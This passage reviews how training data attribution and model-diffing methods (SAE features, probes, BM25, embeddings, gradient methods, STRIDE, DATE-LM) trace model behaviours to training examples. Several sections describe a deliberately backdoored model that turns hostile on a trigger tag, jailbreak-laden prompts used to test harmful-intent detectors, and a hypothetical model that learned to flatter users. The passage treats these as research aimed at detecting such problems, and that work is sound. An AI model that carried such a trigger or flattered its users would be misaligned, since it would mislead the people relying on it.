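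SAE features can also find texts that have a property without mentioning it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary text embeddings returned a document about loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating itself. Across six collections of texts, the SAE generally matched or beat embeddings and BM25, even when those methods used queries expanded by a language model. It did best on chat data similar to its training data. This could help find texts that show traits such as flattery, but a language model judged which texts were relevant, and the test did not measure whether the texts influenced any model.

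In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage. They improved the language-model method and compared it with an adapted SAE method on three pairs of models. The two were about equally accurate, but the SAE method's descriptions were narrower. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language-model method identified more tables, while the SAE method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language-model method detected that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had shortened a model's answers from about 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers.

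The prompts also limit what such comparisons can find. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes simple AI agents that search for differences by writing their own prompts. This may reveal rare differences that a fixed set of prompts would miss.

Comparing activations inside two models can reveal changes that their answers don't show. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that they had trained to turn hostile whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They used crosscoders, a type of SAE that reads several layers at once, and a procedure from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2024) that separates the effects of new data from those of a changed model. Without using any knowledge of the tag, they found features that had no counterpart before the training and used them as targets for Concept Influence. The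 resulting rankings had an average precision of up to 0.946 at finding the harmful examples, compared with 0.5 for a random order.

This was a toy case, and they did not retrain the model without the examples they found. All the harmful examples contained the same tag, so counting unusual words would probably have found them too. In larger models the new features may be harder to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many unrelated texts.

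### Google DeepMind's negative results

When the trait is known in advance, a probe may be better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on prompts from other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a detector based on a few SAE features to generalise better, because it would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns.

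The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both the training prompts and new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

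Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority as a result, citing similar findings by other groups. Their experiment involved no data attribution or retraining, so it doesn't show that SAEs fail to find influential examples. But if no feature represents a trait well, ranking training data by a feature will miss many examples that display the trait. SAEs have a related flaw called feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on texts that a more specific feature covers.

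Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for checking data. The features quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket, which a probe could have exploited. The team accepts that it could probably have found these differences without an SAE, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results using simple methods that spot accidental correlations and detect poor-quality data without SAEs.

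## Do cheap and expensive methods pick the same examples?

Text searches, probes and language-model judges have matched gradient methods on several of the tests so far. But two methods can perform equally well while choosing different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares the examples chosen by 12 methods from four families.

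| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Dot product, cosine, LESS-style gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser, influence function |
| Internal states | Last hidden state, average hidden state, attention patterns |
| Text embeddings | Two embedding models with 8 billion parameters each |
| Word overlap | BM25, TF-IDF (an older relative of BM25), Jaccard similarity (the share of words that two texts have in common) |

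One study fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, it compared the methods on 1,000 random training texts. Its word-overlap scores count two texts as similar if they share words with the same other training texts. This is less direct than an ordinary keyword search, so the results may not hold exactly for plain BM25.

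### Three kinds of agreement

Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement in three ways:

- Similar representations. Each method turns a text into a vector, such as a gradient or an embedding. This measure takes the similarities between all pairs of texts under each method and checks whether the two sets of similarities match.
- Similar rankings. This is the correlation between the two methods' rankings of all 1,000 texts for the same query.
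- Agreement on pairs. Given one method's scores for two texts, can a simple regression predict which of the two the other method ranks higher? Guessing gives 50%.

Methods from the same family generally had similar representations and agreed on pairs, while methods from different families mostly did neither. Accuracy on pairs was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and text embeddings. These patterns changed little across models and datasets.

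Full rankings agreed much less. Only the two embedding models produced clearly similar rankings, so even two gradient methods can produce quite different lists. Kowal and colleagues also found this when they compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions.

The pair measure is more closely related to the ranking measure than it looks. The regression has a single weight for each query, so it can only assume that the second method orders every pair as the first does, or that it orders every pair the opposite way. Let τ be the share of pairs that the two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The accuracy for one query is then about

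accuracy ≈ (1 + |τ|) / 2

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5, and a method that exactly reverses another's ranking gets 100%. Schoenegger and Roth report high accuracy between gradient similarity and the influence function but a negligible correlation between their full rankings. Both results can hold only if the two methods rank the texts in opposite orders for many queries. The paper's influence formula has a minus sign that the plain dot product lacks, which may partly explain this. High accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't show that one method can replace another, because the user would also need to know when to reverse the ranking.

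### Can a cheap method make the shortlist?

A developer might use a cheap method to shortlist promising texts and compute gradients only for those. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a cheap method from the same family as the expensive one. The table uses a rough calculation to show why this could matter. It gives how many of the expensive method's top ten texts would reach the shortlist if the cheap method picked 10,000 texts from a corpus of a million and both methods' scores followed bell curves.

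| Agreement on pairs | Top ten texts on the shortlist |
|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated methods) | 0.1 |
| 65% | About 4 |
| 75% | About 9 |

However, the advice is hard to follow for anyone trying to avoid computing gradients, because most gradient-based methods need a gradient for every training text.

Agreement on random pairs may also understate how well a shortlist would work. In most random pairs, neither text has much to do with the query, so their order hardly matters. If ten texts out of 1,000 are relevant, and two methods rank those ten identically at the top but order the rest at random, they agree on only 51% of pairs. A shortlist from either method would still contain all ten. But Schoenegger and Roth also used a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. It too showed clear agreement only between the embedding models, so the disagreement evidently isn't limited to irrelevant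 texts.

The type of corpus probably matters too. Grosse and colleagues found keyword search an efficient first step on a web corpus, where most texts have nothing to do with the query. In a fine-tuning dataset, many examples share the same instructions. Schoenegger and Roth read some of the results and found that BM25 often matched these instructions instead of the task. The gradient, hidden-state and embedding methods sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ends. In both, the model explains a limit on what it can do, but the subjects differ, so a keyword search would probably not connect them.

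Another possible shortcut is to prompt the model, which Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) call in-context probing in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*. For example, one could put a training example in front of a question and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. This takes a forward pass but no gradient. The scores correlated well with gradient scores when the task resembled the training data in both type and content, and models fine-tuned on the examples each method selected performed about equally well. Experiments with synthetic linear regression problems gave similar results.

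That condition rules out some of the cases where attribution would be most useful. In emergent misalignment, the training data has little in common with the resulting behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a prompt-based score to correlate with the gradient score.

### STRIDE: estimating effects from activations

Most cheap scores measure how much a training example resembles the query. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, instead try to estimate from activations what datamodels learn from retraining, which is how the output depends on the examples in the training set. The method has four steps:

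1. Assign each training example to several randomly chosen subsets.
2. For each subset, train a small add-on that reads the frozen model's activations and adjusts its predictions. The training rewards better predictions on the subset's texts, and penalises changes to other texts and effects that don't add up across examples.
3. Run the query with each add-on in turn and record how much its loss falls.
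4. Look for a small number of examples that would explain these measurements.

The last step, called sparse recovery, finds the scores w that minimise

½ · ‖y − Mw‖² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

Here y lists the measurements, and M is a table of ones and zeros showing which examples are in which subsets. The second term penalises large scores, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

Suppose there are six examples and four subsets, A to D, and each example belongs to a different pair of subsets. The loss falls by 3 with the add-on for either B or C, and doesn't change with the add-on for either A or D. One solution gives the example in BC a score of 3 and the others 0. Another gives the examples in AB, AC, BD and CD scores of 1.5 each, the one in AD −3, and the one in BC 0. The absolute values add up to 3 in the first solution and 9 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

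This works only if few examples matter. Ignoring a constant factor, finding k influential examples among n takes about k·ln(n/k) measurements. For 50 examples among 11.4 million, that is 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets in their largest experiment. If a thousand near-copies shared the influence equally, finding them would take about 9,300 measurements. STRIDE typically gave non-zero scores to about 55 examples per query in pretraining data, but the penalty forces most scores to zero, so this doesn't show that only 55 examples mattered.

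Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on small language models they had pretrained. The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and the time to score 500 queries for the 1.38-billion-parameter model on one H100. GTE is a text-embedding model, and AirRep is an embedding model designed for attribution. The times for LoGra and AirRep were extrapolated from partial runs.

| Method | LDS, 897 million parameters | LDS, 1.38 billion parameters | Hours |
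|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| AirRep | 0.144 | – | 116.1 |
| STRIDE | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE had the highest LDS and took far less time than LoGra or AirRep. But its LDS of 0.167 is low, and GTE reached about three quarters of that in less than a third of STRIDE's time. On fine-tuning data, STRIDE beat AirRep on two datasets and lost to it on two. In a tail-patch test, training on STRIDE's top-ranked examples had almost the same effect as training on random ones, and in two of 12 comparisons the random examples had the larger effect.

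The add-ons learn only from the texts in each subset, and the method uses no retrained models, so the claim that it measures causes depends on tests like the LDS. Dagli and colleagues also describe the add-ons as fitted to the results of retraining, which is incorrect.

Two methods' choices can have little in common. In one experiment, a 500-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on web text containing copies of maths test problems. A method counted as finding a copy if it gave that copy one of its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores when queried with the same problem. LoGra found 62.1% of the copies and STRIDE found 32.6%. Together they found 74.2%, close to the roughly 74.5% expected if their successes were independent. Knowing that LoGra had found a copy therefore gave almost no information about whether STRIDE would. AirRep found 91.9% of the copies, which is unsurprising because their text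 was identical to the query.

### Where simple baselines do as well

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient methods with simpler baselines on three practical tasks: selecting training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts.

For pretraining, each method chose 100,000 of a million web texts, and a billion-parameter model then trained on them for 200 steps. For fine-tuning, each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average score on seven tests after pretraining, and scores for general knowledge (MMLU), maths (GSM8K) and reasoning (BBH) after fine-tuning.

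| Selection method | Pretraining | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.8 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 50.2 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 50.3 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | – | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Classifier for educational value | 50.6 | – | – | – |

In pretraining, BM25 did as well as gradient cosine, although selecting data with gradients and then training took 11 times as much computation as training alone. The best method was a classifier that doesn't use the query. In fine-tuning, neither gradient method beat the random average on any of the three tests. The methods are hard to distinguish here partly because the choice of data made so little difference.

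For the second task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one and below 0.01 for a random order. In a harder version, they added safe refusals of harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
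|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |

Hidden-state similarity was nearly perfect until the refusals were added. It then confused unsafe answers with safe ones on the same subjects, as the gradient methods did. WildGuard's performance hardly changed. More computation did not necessarily help. In a test on a smaller Llama model, without the added refusals, EK-FAC took 12 GPU hours and scored 0.609, while gradient cosine took 1.25 GPU hours and scored 0.686.

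The queries in this test were unsafe answers that the researchers already had. When they used unsafe answers written by the model instead, the gradient methods failed. LESS's score, for example, fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on one set of unsafe examples. This is a serious problem because an investigator usually starts with something the model wrote.

They also retrained the model without the 30 examples each method ranked highest. Removing LESS's examples led to fewer unsafe answers than removing those chosen by hidden-state similarity on all three test sets, even though LESS was much worse at finding unsafe examples. But on one test set, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 60% to 74% after they removed the examples chosen by hidden-state similarity. Since nearly all of those examples were probably unsafe, the rise suggests that chance variation between training runs is large.

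### Finding the evidence and changing the answer

The fact-tracing results in DATE-LM show a clearer difference between the two goals. In one experiment, the training set contained ten supporting examples for each fact. In another, about half the examples on each of 20 subjects had false answers, such as Canada instead of Italy, and the query was a false answer the model had learned to give. The researchers removed each method's top ten examples (the top ten per subject in the second experiment) and retrained the model. The results are again for Llama 3.1 8B, and "found" means the share of the correct sources that appeared in the top 50.

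| Method | True facts: found | True answers after removal | False facts: found | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 39.3% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 37.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 29.3% | 49.1% | 23.0% |
| Gradient cosine | 25.7% | – | 62.6% | 1.0% |

For true facts, BM25 found most of the supporting examples and LESS found almost none, yet removing the examples LESS selected lowered the model's accuracy more. For false facts, hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine found the same number of sources, but removing the examples gradient cosine selected had a much larger effect.

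The experiment had no control that removed random examples, so it is unclear how much of these falls came from removing the chosen ones. The researchers picked questions on which the original model had given the false answer five times out of five, so some answers would probably have changed after any retraining. Removing ten examples per subject also left about 50 with false answers. The differences between methods are still informative, though each method's result comes from a single retrained model.

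### Different examples, same behaviour

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods from different families perform similarly because they rank individual examples in a similar order. They did not test this, and their results show little such agreement across most families. A simpler explanation is that training data is redundant, which means many different sets of examples can be removed with the same effect.

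Suppose 20 of 100 fine-tuning examples flatter the user, and the trained model flatters the user 20% of the time. Method A's top ten are the first ten flattering examples, and method B's are the other ten.

| Examples removed | Flattering examples left | Flattery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Method A's ten | 10 of 90 | 11% |
| Method B's ten | 10 of 90 | 11% |
| Ten at random, on average | 18 of 90 | 20% |
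| Both methods' lists | 0 of 80 | 0% |

The two lists have no examples in common, but they do equally well in a remove-and-retrain test, and both clearly beat the random control. Any ten of the 20 flattering examples would do as well, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten. Two methods can therefore pick different examples and get equal results without either being wrong.

Redundancy can also explain why different methods are equally good at selecting data. Dagli and colleagues had each method choose 1,000 of 100,000 examples for each of 66 tasks, then fine-tuned a model on each selection. The average score was 49.5 with TF-IDF's selections, 49.9 with LoGra's, 49.7 with STRIDE's and 43.0 with random ones. On the same dataset, TF-IDF had an LDS of only 0.025, while STRIDE had 0.193. Choosing useful examples for a task evidently doesn't require accurate estimates of each one's effect, probably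 because many examples teach the same thing.

Removing both lists together would show whether two methods had found different parts of the same cause. In the flattery example, removing both eliminates the behaviour, while removing either one alone does not. DATE-LM did not include this test, so its results are compatible with redundancy but don't establish it.

The argument doesn't apply when a model learned an unusual sentence from a single document, because no other document can substitute for it. If two methods then name different documents as the source, at least one is wrong.
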